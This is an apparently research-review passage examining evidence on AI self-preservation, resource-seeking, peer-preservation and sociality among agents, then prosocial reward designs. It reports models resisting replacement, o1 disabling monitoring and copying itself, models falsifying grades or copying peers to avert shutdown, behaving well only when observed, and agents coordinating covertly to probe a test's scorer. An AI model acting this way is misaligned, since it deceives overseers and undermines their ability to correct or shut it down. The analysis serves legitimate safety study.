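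Researchers who look for other failures keep finding them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for scenarios in which newer models would misbehave, then ran each model 20 times to estimate how often it did. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. In one scenario, one model wrote in 60% of runs that it might be in a test. Results like these show that a failure is possible, but they are poor evidence about which model is safest.

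### Models that judge their own replacement

Safety training teaches many models to deny wanting to survive, so asking them about it isn't very informative. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent judgements instead. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether to replace the one in use with the other. The model answered twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement.

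Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 computer-generated scenarios in which a replacement system was always better on average than the one in use, by up to five points. Their self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system, but recommends switching when it is the replacement. If the two systems average 80% and 82%, for example, a model could reasonably think the two-point gain is or isn't worth the trouble of switching, but a model that changes its answer in this way is basing it on its role.

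Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The table gives a selection, with each model's score on a test of difficult science questions as a rough measure of capability.

| Model | Self-preservation rate | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 77.7% | 85.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 68.3% |
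| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 83.4% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would have a rate of 25%. But it would also argue against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues say this was extremely rare. The biased models typically invented integration costs and other problems with switching when they were the system in use, and dismissed the same problems when they were the replacement. They did this most when the scores were close.

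To check whether the models were just arguing for whichever side the prompt gave them, Migliarini and colleagues asked the same models to compare the systems as outside evaluators. The answers models gave as the replacement mostly agreed with those they gave as evaluators. In the most biased models, the answers given as the system in use agreed weakly or not at all. So the inconsistency came mainly from resisting replacement, since arguing for the assigned side would have biased the answers in both roles. A model could still have learned from human writing how people defend their jobs, and the test can't distinguish this from a motive of the model's own.

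Reasoning from an assigned goal doesn't explain the pattern well. A model pursuing only that goal should have recommended whichever system would do the job better. More reasoning should also have made any instrumental reason for survival easier to find, but it usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot.

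Models that reason more may also be better at recognising a test. When Migliarini and colleagues added "This is an evaluation" to the prompt, the rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% for the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. The ordinary version's rate hardly changed. However, the reasoning version's original rate had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between runs, so some of the drop could be chance.

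The ordinary Qwen model's rate also depended on how the prompt described the replacement, falling from 76.6% to 67.9% when the new system was called a fine-tuned version of the old one. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument about copies, since a similar successor is more likely to share its predecessor's goals. But the model could also be imitating people who would rather hand a business to their children than to a stranger. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%, so the bias could be reduced but was not easy to remove completely.

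A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. In a version with models' real names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any rival as its replacement, including some with worse scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor in 89% of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Some models seem to favour related models as well as themselves. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* discusses models that protect other models from shutdown.

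### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

If rewards for finishing tasks cause self-preservation, it should become more common as reinforcement learning continues. An early hint of this came from training on human preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues, who found that models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The models were answering a questionnaire, so the results don't show what they would have done.

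Yufei He and co-authors (2025) asked more directly whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. They wrote InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios covering shutdown avoidance, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. But it is hard to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing finished models, because they usually differ in many other ways.

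Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this difficulty by following a single model through its training. They ran the 76 scenarios on 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of the smaller reasoning model of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its checkpoints. The last stage of training rewarded the model when a program confirmed that its answer was correct.

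After training on example answers, the model's responses showed instrumental reasoning in 19 of the 76 scenarios (25.0%). Training on preferences raised this to 38.2%. During reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the rate reached 46.1% at around step 200, then fell to 11.8% (9 scenarios) in the finished model.

So the behaviour did not rise steadily with this kind of reinforcement learning, and most of the early increase came before that training began. The peak may also be partly due to chance, because it is the highest of 13 intermediate readings and the readings on either side were 34.2% and 38.2%.

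The fall from 19 scenarios to 9 is better supported. If the training had made no difference, a drop this large would occur at most about 3% of the time. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although Alparslan and colleagues tested it only at the start and end.

The judging is a serious weakness. GPT-4o decided whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same answers as a check on GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 69% of answers on average, 55% at the peak and 88% at the end. The agreement at the peak is barely better than chance, because two judges that each flagged 46% of answers at random would agree about half the time. The final figure is also less impressive than it seems, because random judges that each flagged 12% of answers would agree 79% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues trust the overall decline more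 than the individual rates, and suggest having people check a sample of the answers.

The experiment also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the limit could have cut off more of their answers before they proposed anything harmful. And a model that writes less about self-preservation might still act to preserve itself.

The result is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more self-preservation. It is much less informative about agents like o3, which can act on a computer and may have had a very different mix of training tasks. Rewarding a model for correct maths gives it little incentive to resist shutdown unless shutdowns can interrupt its work during training.

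Wording also has a large effect in these scenarios. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short passage to the end of each one. When the passage encouraged the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B to keep itself running and hold on to the resources it needed, 81.7% of its answers showed instrumental behaviour. When the passage demanded openness and acceptance of human overrides, 2.8% did. Hoscilowicz didn't test the scenarios without an added passage, so the figures show how easily a user can push the model in either direction but not how it behaves by default.

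### How much depends on the goal

If a model is reasoning from its goal, a stronger goal should lead to more resistance. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 by giving it a strongly worded goal and letting it discover that its operators planned to replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, and to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1%. The difference could mean that o1 was reasoning from its goal, or that it takes forceful instructions too literally.

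The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined such effects on a much larger scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 artificial environments, tested 23 models in them, and varied 12 features of the environments. They called six features strategic, such as whether people were monitoring the model or threatening its continued operation, because these would matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date or an explicit instruction to avoid misbehaviour. AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports more than 600,000 runs.

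Strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in unsanctioned behaviour, such as deleting messages that suggested restricting the AI. The most influential were whether the model had an explicit goal and whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted. Each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a misbehaviour rate of 10% of runs to about 14%.

Threats to the model's continued operation were also among the strategic features, but they mattered less than goals did. This is easier to explain if models are protecting their goals than if they mainly fear being switched off. UK AISI doesn't know why the features have these effects, since a conflict might just draw the model's attention to an option it would otherwise have missed. The even split between strategic and non-strategic features depends on which features the researchers chose.

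If better reasoning were the main cause, strategic features should matter more in more capable models. Järviniemi and colleagues found no such trend overall, although they found some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts. Given this and the DeepMind results, reasoning from a goal best explains the maths test, while imitation better explains the blackmail and the inconsistent judgements about replacement.

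### Evidence about resources

The evidence that language models seek resources is much thinner than the evidence about survival. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Self-preservation is one of the eight, but resource acquisition isn't, and neither of the self-preservation studies it reviews tested for resource-seeking. The paper rates self-preservation itself only "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the quality of the evidence on models available up to mid-2025, not an estimate of probability.

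Some experiments come close to testing resource acquisition. A model that breaks into a computer system gains access it did not have, and a model that copies itself needs somewhere to run the copy. InstrumentalEval includes scenarios of both kinds, but Alparslan and colleagues and Hoscilowicz combine them with scenarios about shutdown and deception in their main results, so a change in the combined rate may not involve resources. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of whether AI systems can replicate themselves, with conflicting results.

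Models may still tend to acquire resources despite the lack of evidence. Palisade's test was unlikely to reveal such a tendency, because a model with a few maths problems to solve already has everything it needs. A model reasoning from a short task would have little use for another cluster, just as the coffee robot had almost no use for a third battery, but it should seek more resources for a long or uncertain project. If reward is the cause, a model should take whatever raised its score in training, whereas imitation might lead it to seek money it has no use for.

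Researchers could test for resource-seeking directly by giving a theorem-proving model a set of theorems that it can prove with its own processors, and leaving a second cluster unlocked. They could then vary the length of the job and how clearly the instructions forbid using the second cluster. They would also need a version in which the extra processors don't help, because a model that took them anyway would not be taking them to finish its proofs.

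## How AI agents behave toward one another

Developers have not designed most AI agents to want company, so how they behave when they meet is some evidence about whether sociality has to be designed in. Agents would look social if they adjusted to each other, returned to the same partners, settled on shared norms and objected when others broke them, or helped each other even when it set back their own goals. An agent could do any of these for strategic reasons, even the last if it expected help in return, so the behaviour doesn't prove a social motive. But an agent that did none of them despite having every opportunity would probably be indifferent to company.

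Holtz (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that very active agents can seem social when they are reacting separately to the same popular post, or writing posts that nobody answers. If a hundred agents each write "great point" under one post, the page looks busy, but no two agents have had a conversation.

### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents write posts, comment, vote, and form communities around topics. Officially, people can only watch. Agents typically join through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language model agent running on its owner's computer.

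Holtz studied the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 115,000 comments. In the network of replies, connected agents were an average of about three steps apart. Human social networks have similarly short paths, but so do many networks that aren't social. The conversations were very shallow, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back only about 20% of the time, compared with the 30–70% Holtz cites for some human networks. About a third of all messages were exact copies of other messages.

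Later studies found even less reciprocity. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of about 1% over the first twelve days, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 3.3% over forty days. The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts and could collect at most 100 per post, so they missed any exchange further down a thread. The comparisons with humans are also rough. The 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter, for example, is the share of people who follow each other, not the share who talk to each other.

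Few agents stayed long enough to form lasting ties. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of accounts acted only once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments became inactive more than two days before the study ended. They also found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program trained on human debates to classify how comments related to the posts above them. It found no argumentative connection for about 65% of the comments. This result probably understates how much the agents engaged with each other, because a joke or a word of thanks can be a sociable reply without supporting an argument.

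### Why two studies disagree

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. They converted about 290,000 posts, made up to 8 February, into lists of numbers representing each post's meaning. Posts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so they could measure whether an agent's writing had moved towards or away from something.

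The researchers first tested whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten, picked out the most and least popular posts in each group, and checked which the next ten posts resembled more. The next ten were no closer to the popular posts than to the unpopular ones. The results looked almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random.

Li and colleagues then compared the twenty posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the twenty it wrote afterwards. Its writing became no more similar to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. They also found no lasting leaders, since the agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. When they posted 45 requests for recommendations of influential users or notable posts, only one drew recommendations of users or posts that existed.

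*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as much more sociable. Using data on 148,000 agents up to 28 February, it concludes that they respond strongly to social rewards, converge on their communities' norms, and enforce those norms.

Their evidence about rewards is weaker than it seems. For each agent, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one, and they took a share above 50% to mean that the votes had encouraged the agent to post more. The average share was about 60% among the agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval), but about 35% among those halfway down the ranking.

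A gap like this could appear even if no agent paid any attention to votes. Suppose an agent writes *n* posts and each is equally likely to be its most popular. On average, the share of its posts that comes after the most popular one is

(*n* − 1)/(2*n*),

which is 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% for one with three and 45% for one with ten. If agents with little karma also tended to have few posts, they would have lower shares for this reason alone.

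The formula never gives more than 50%, so it can't explain the 60%. But an agent's most popular post may have tended to come early in its history, when the site was new and had less competition for votes. Price and colleagues found that the earliest quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with about 2 for the latest quarter, although the early accounts also had longer to collect them. An agent whose most popular post was its fourth of ten would have a share of 60% whether or not the votes affected the agent.

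Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their own profile descriptions after their most popular post. But agents' writing drifted from their profiles over time anyway, and the researchers didn't compare these agents with similar ones that had received no such reward. Li and colleagues' shuffled votes provide that kind of comparison, so theirs is a more convincing test of whether votes changed what agents wrote. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can drift from its profile without moving towards whatever was popular.

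The vote counts may be unreliable. Price and colleagues recorded a post with 886,840 upvotes, but the highest count Zerhoudi and colleagues report is 7,858, even though they collected about 65 times as many posts over a longer period. Either the site changed its totals or the two data sets recorded different things. Either way, it is harder to tell what agents could have been responding to.

Whether agent communities have norms depends on what counts as a norm. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group shared a clear pattern. The model identified such a pattern in at least one group in 130 communities. But posts can follow the same pattern because agents received the same instructions or copied the same template, even if no agent learned what its community expected. Zerhoudi and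 colleagues measured subject matter instead and found that about 92% of the communities they analysed covered nearly every topic, and that the chess community discussed other subjects but not chess.

Feng and colleagues have better evidence that agents enforced norms. On 9 February, automated posts creating a kind of digital token flooded the site and made up 96% of that day's posts. The researchers found 886 distinct posts discussing the tokens in unrelated communities. About a third were complaints, including some from communities that the flood had not reached. The complaints resemble the way people object to spam on forums, and the agents may have learned this from forums in their training text. Feng and colleagues don't show that the complaints changed anyone's behaviour.

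Li and colleagues' data ended the day before this episode. Moltbook was changing so quickly that studies a few weeks apart got quite different results. The share of posts with at least one comment was about 95% in Holtz's data, 81% in Li and colleagues' and 40% in Zerhoudi and colleagues'.

The studies also differ in how long an effect must last to count. Feng and colleagues found that hostility could spread within a discussion. About 14% of the comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with about 4% of those on other posts. The difference may arise because some subjects provoke hostility from everyone. But language models could plausibly respond to the tone of the text in front of them without carrying that tone into their next post. Such an agent would adjust to others within a conversation, but Li and colleagues would rightly find that the conversation had no lasting influence on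 it.

### Instructions, owners and memory

Agents on Moltbook were prompted to take part, so their comments don't show that they wanted company. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent joining through OpenClaw downloaded a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals, every half hour from early February. The steps were to read the feed, perhaps comment, and perhaps write a post. The site's instructions also urged agents to "be the friend who shows up".

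Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to see what happened when the site changed them. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist. This may help explain why 97% of comments received no upvotes. When the site limited how much new agents could do on their first day, the average number of posts and comments per new agent fell by 88%.

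Some apparent effects are harder to interpret. The site banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community on 14 February, and the daily number of such posts there was 83% lower in the week after the ban than in the week before. But the week before included the flood of 9 February, which might have died down anyway. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in that community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

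People may also have been behind some of the most striking behaviour. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li, who found that humans had started many of the episodes that went viral. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw, which also suggested that the site did little or nothing to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Other accounts may have been simple scripts. The most active agent that Zerhoudi and colleagues followed performed almost 59,000 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is far too fast for a language model to read each post and write a reply.

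It is also unclear how much the agents could remember. Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the agents kept no lasting memory between sessions. This matters because an agent that forgets its partners can't form ties with them, even if it is inclined to, or learn from earlier votes.

Moltbook is poor evidence that AI agents are social by nature, and only moderate evidence that they are indifferent to one another. Its accounts had thousands of potential partners and constant encouragement to interact, yet very few returned to the same partners. However, some may have lacked the memory to do so, or may not have been run by agents at all.

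### Conventions between strangers

Language models can adjust to each other over a longer period when given a record of past encounters and a reason to coordinate. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* by repeatedly pairing agents at random from groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't.

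Each agent had access only to the results of its own recent rounds, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, whole groups came to use the same name. An agent that has matched twice on one name and failed on two others will probably choose the successful name again, which makes that name a better choice for its next partner too. Small advantages like this, repeated across many pairs, can spread through the group without anyone planning it.

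Ashery and colleagues also found that a group could favour a particular name even when its members had shown no preference for it individually. A few agents that always chose a different name could sometimes switch the whole group to it. Testing models one at a time would therefore miss some of what they do together.

This is a shared convention, but it doesn't require any concern for others, since each agent was trying to score points and could do so only by matching its partner. Still, the same general kind of system as Moltbook's agents adjusts to its partners when it can remember earlier rounds and has something to gain. Inability is therefore a less likely explanation for how little Moltbook's agents adjusted, except for those without memory.

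### Agents with nothing to do

People often look for company when they have no work to do, so leaving an agent without a task might show whether it wants company too. Stefan Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from several companies in a continuous loop, with a lasting memory but no assigned goal. Over 18 runs, some agents organised their own projects and worked on them over many cycles, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest wrote philosophical reflections on what they were. Certain models did the same thing in every run.

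None of these patterns is mainly about seeking company, and none shows signs of the growing desire for contact that mice showed when researchers isolated them. But Szeider ran each agent without other agents to talk to, so we can't tell from his study whether they would have preferred to be with others. The self-examination need not come from a deep interest in the subject, because a model with no task and a record of its own earlier output has little else to write about.

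A better test would let an idle agent choose between working on a project and opening a conversation with another agent. Researchers could vary how long the agent had been alone. If it needed company as the mice did, it should open more conversations after a longer time alone and fewer after a long conversation.

### Protecting another model

The most direct evidence of agents helping each other comes from experiments on peer-preservation, in which a model acts to prevent another model's shutdown or deletion. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models that were current around the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight protected other models in at least some conditions.

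*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a follow-up by other researchers, describes the design in more detail. The model being tested is given a routine office task, such as grading another AI's work or moving files off an old server. A company file or a summary in the model's memory describes how well the two have worked together and includes a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In the grading tasks, the other AI's work is too poor to pass, so an honest grade will lead to that AI's shutdown. In the file tasks, following the instructions means leaving the other AI behind or deleting it.

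Some models gave the other AI a better grade than it deserved. Others changed a setting to prevent the shutdown, or copied the other AI to a safer place. Some followed their instructions only when they thought someone was watching. Potter and colleagues report that models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more. The highest rate they found was 99%. Models were also more likely to protect themselves when another AI was present.

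Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that peer preservation "was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The models were therefore not simply obeying an instruction. However, the researchers put the history of the relationship where the model would find it. A file describing a colleague as exceptionally trustworthy, placed just before a task that will end that colleague's existence, could suggest a story about loyalty without any instruction to be loyal.

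The follow-up tested five of the eight models and mostly found the same pattern, in which models protected better partners more. It used 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points around a rate of 50%, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model with their own unchanged setup, so its developer may have changed the model.

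### Solidarity, harm or imitation

Models might protect each other out of solidarity with fellow AIs. The follow-up tested this by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much they protected people compared with AIs. Samples of this size could miss a modest difference, but they should have revealed a strong loyalty to other AIs.

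Another possibility is that models are applying their safety training too broadly. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that a model trained not to cause harm may count deleting a working AI as harm. This would explain why the models treated people and AIs alike. It also fits the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. But it doesn't explain why a good working relationship makes a difference, since shutting down an unhelpful AI would harm it just as much.

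Researchers at Duke University also raise the possibility that models imitate the loyalty in human writing. People are more likely to bend the rules for a colleague who has been good to them. Imitation would explain why the relationship affected the models' behaviour and why they treated people and AIs similarly. But this explanation is difficult to disprove. If the models had favoured AIs, imitation could have explained that too, because fiction contains plenty of machines that take each other's side.

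The models might also be acting strategically to keep a reliable partner. Potter and colleagues' scenarios present the two agents as coworkers, so a model could expect to need the other's help again. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the two will never work together again. A strategic model should then stop favouring the better partner, while one that was imitating loyalty, or really cared about its partner, might not.

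In the follow-up, the rate at which models protected their partners rose with more reasoning in Gemini 3 Flash but fell in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. If strategy were the main cause, one might expect the rate to rise in all three. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause in Kimi K2.5, because in 99% of the cases where it misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

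Accidents may account for some of the results in weaker models. In the follow-up, which tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the smaller models generally misbehaved more, but the quality of the relationship only sometimes made a difference. The experiments measured copying by what the model did, not why, so a small model that moved the wrong file by mistake could get the same score as one that deliberately rescued a colleague.

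Training can also change the form of the behaviour without making it much less common. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour was 16.3% after training on example answers and 15.1% in the finished model. Between those two stages, copying the other AI to a different server fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while following the rules only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only for copying would have thought that training had removed most of the problem.

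It is debatable whether the models gave up or risked anything to help their partners. In one task, the model's instructions included a warning that its operators would retrain or replace it if it disobeyed while they were monitoring it. A model that protected its partner despite the warning would be taking a risk. But a model that helps only when nobody is watching avoids that risk, and the user bears the consequences instead.

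### Coordination outside a laboratory scenario

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission during a test of their hacking abilities, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

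METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, their cooperation was strategic, because they were all looking for the same information and sharing what they found saved each of them work. They may not have needed the repeated dealings that sustain cooperation between rivals, since agents with the same task have less reason to cheat each other.

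The incident provides much stronger evidence than Moltbook that agents can organise themselves. Moltbook's designers built a meeting place and gave agents a checklist for using it, but the agents mostly didn't engage with what the others said. OpenAI's agents created their own way to communicate and used it for a common purpose, although their developers had tried to keep them apart. The difference probably depended more on whether the agents had something to gain than on how sociable they were.

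*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* says the agents took unauthorised actions to help their peers, and presents this as a reason to take experiments on peer-preservation seriously. It is a good reason to study groups of agents as well as single ones, but agents that share a goal will often help each other just by pursuing it. The help would be better evidence of a social motive if the agents had kept helping after learning everything they needed for themselves.

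## Ways to design social motives into AI

Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its utility function gives weight only to chess, so an obvious remedy is to give weight to people too. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) expects military and economic competition to produce autonomous systems that behave antisocially unless people design them very carefully. He thinks the combined effect of their drives will probably be bad unless designers add prosocial terms to their utility functions.

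A prosocial term in an AI's utility function depends on how well somebody else is doing. Suppose the prover's utility is the number of theorems it proves plus half the number that another AI proves. If lending the other AI a processor means that the prover proves 4 fewer theorems and the other AI proves 10 more, the loan raises the prover's utility by 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, so the prover makes it. In general, the prover helps when *w* × *b* > *c*, where *w* is the weight on the other AI's theorems, *b* is the other AI's gain and *c* is the prover's loss. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with a weight the designer chooses in place of relatedness, which depends on ancestry.

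In practice, designers of learning systems can write the term only into the reward function, and the agent may not adopt it as a goal.

### Guilt, envy and influence

One well-studied prosocial term penalises inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took it from an economic model of why people care about fairness. With two agents, each one's utility is

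own reward − *α* × (amount it is behind) − *β* × (amount it is ahead).

Hughes and colleagues loosely call the *α* penalty envy and the *β* penalty guilt. In a larger group, the envy penalty depends on how far the agent falls behind the others on average, and the guilt penalty on how far it is ahead of them on average.

Suppose one agent gets 10 points and the other gets 2. With a guilt weight of 0.5, the outcome is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 to the richer agent. An equal split of the 12 points would also be worth 6, so the agent has no preference. With a higher weight it would rather share, and with a weight above 1 it would discard points to close the gap.

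Guilt of this kind is a concern about being ahead, which is different from caring how well others do. When the two AIs decide each day whether to share a lemma, an AI with a guilt weight of 0.5 shares only if the other does. If the other shares, withholding gives the guilty AI 5 points and the other 0, but guilt reduces the 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by sharing. If the other withholds, the guilty AI gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding, so it withholds too. Two AIs that cared about each other's points as much as their own would share in both cases.

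Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in simple video games with five players. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Ordinary agents didn't keep cleaning, but in groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly and the group collected many more apples. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick an area bare. Guilt helped only a little in this game, but a single envious agent among the five could prevent overpicking by fining greedy players.

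The fines were very wasteful, since each took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained none. Guilty agents gave away their own apples in a similar game. Copying human fairness into a machine can therefore make it spiteful as well as generous.

Timing seems important to how these penalties work. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the benefit disappeared. An agent learns slowly that overpicking today will leave it little to pick much later, but a penalty for being ahead arrives at once. The best results used a guilt weight of only 0.05, which would reduce the richer agent's 10 points to 9.6. So the agents may have learned to cooperate because guilt gave them an early signal, without caring much about equality.

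Hughes and colleagues argue against rewarding every agent for the group's total, because an agent can then collect reward for work the others did and learn to do nothing. They acknowledge that the guilty agents in their own method are easy to exploit. Guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others did. Their method compares how likely another agent is to take each action, given what the first agent did, with how likely it would have been on average across the first agent's alternatives. Suppose a second agent now has a 90% chance of turning left, instead of 50%. The measure they used, called KL divergence, gives

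0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

If the second agent would have behaved the same way regardless, the influence reward is zero.

Groups with this reward collected more apples in both games. In one run of Cleanup, the reward led the influential agent to move only when it was going after an apple. Its movement became a signal that was useful to both agents, and a nearby agent could infer from it that there was an apple beyond its own field of view.

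However, an agent can also influence others by getting in their way, as Jaques and colleagues admit. In a second experiment, they avoided this by rewarding only influence through messages, which the receiver could ignore if the messages didn't help it. An influence reward is unusual in that it could give an agent a reason to want company, because an agent can't influence anyone when it's alone. But an agent that wants company may still treat others badly, since it also needs them around to bully them.

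### Feeling another agent's hunger

An agent can know exactly what another needs and still not help. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) tests this in a simulation based on monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat the food or pass it to a partner that has no other supply. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step.

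The possessor's reward is the reduction in a quantity called its drive, which works like hunger. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy. Yoshida and Man compared a possessor that could see its partner's energy level with one whose own drive included half of its partner's:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

If only the partner is hungry, feeding it reduces the total by about 1.5. If both are hungry, eating reduces the total by about 2.9 and passing the food reduces it by 1.5, so a possessor that looked only one step ahead would eat first.

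The agent with the food didn't share when it could see its partner's hunger but their drives weren't coupled. With coupled drives, it shared even when it couldn't see its partner's energy level, though without that information it passed food indiscriminately. When it had both coupled drives and a view of its partner's energy level, it fed the partner mainly when the partner was hungry. In a version where both agents could move around, one fetched food for a partner that had become too weak to move.

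The result is unsurprising, because the uncoupled possessor's reward gave it no reason to share. But it illustrates why skill at recognising feelings is weak evidence of concern. A language model that can tell from a message that its user is miserable has shown only that it can recognise feelings, and that skill did not lead the possessor to share.

In later work, the possessor had to infer its partner's state from outward signs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave each agent something like a facial expression that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner's expression. In an environment where the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, pairs without coupling survived for about 350 steps on average. A partner that started at its ideal energy level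 would last 333 steps without any food, so these possessors contributed almost nothing. With coupling and a trained reading of expressions, pairs survived for between 2,100 and 2,800 steps.

Some pairs did fairly well, surviving for 1,100 to 1,600 steps, even when the possessor's reading of expressions was untrained and essentially random. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain this. The possessor may not have needed to know much about its partner's hunger, since regular feeding would have kept the partner alive anyway.

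### Treating Bob like oneself

Researchers can train language models, which have no energy level to couple, to process information about others more like information about themselves. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues took this idea from brain research. Unusually altruistic people show more similar activity in one brain region when they feel pain and when they see others in pain, while the activity is less similar in people with psychopathic traits.

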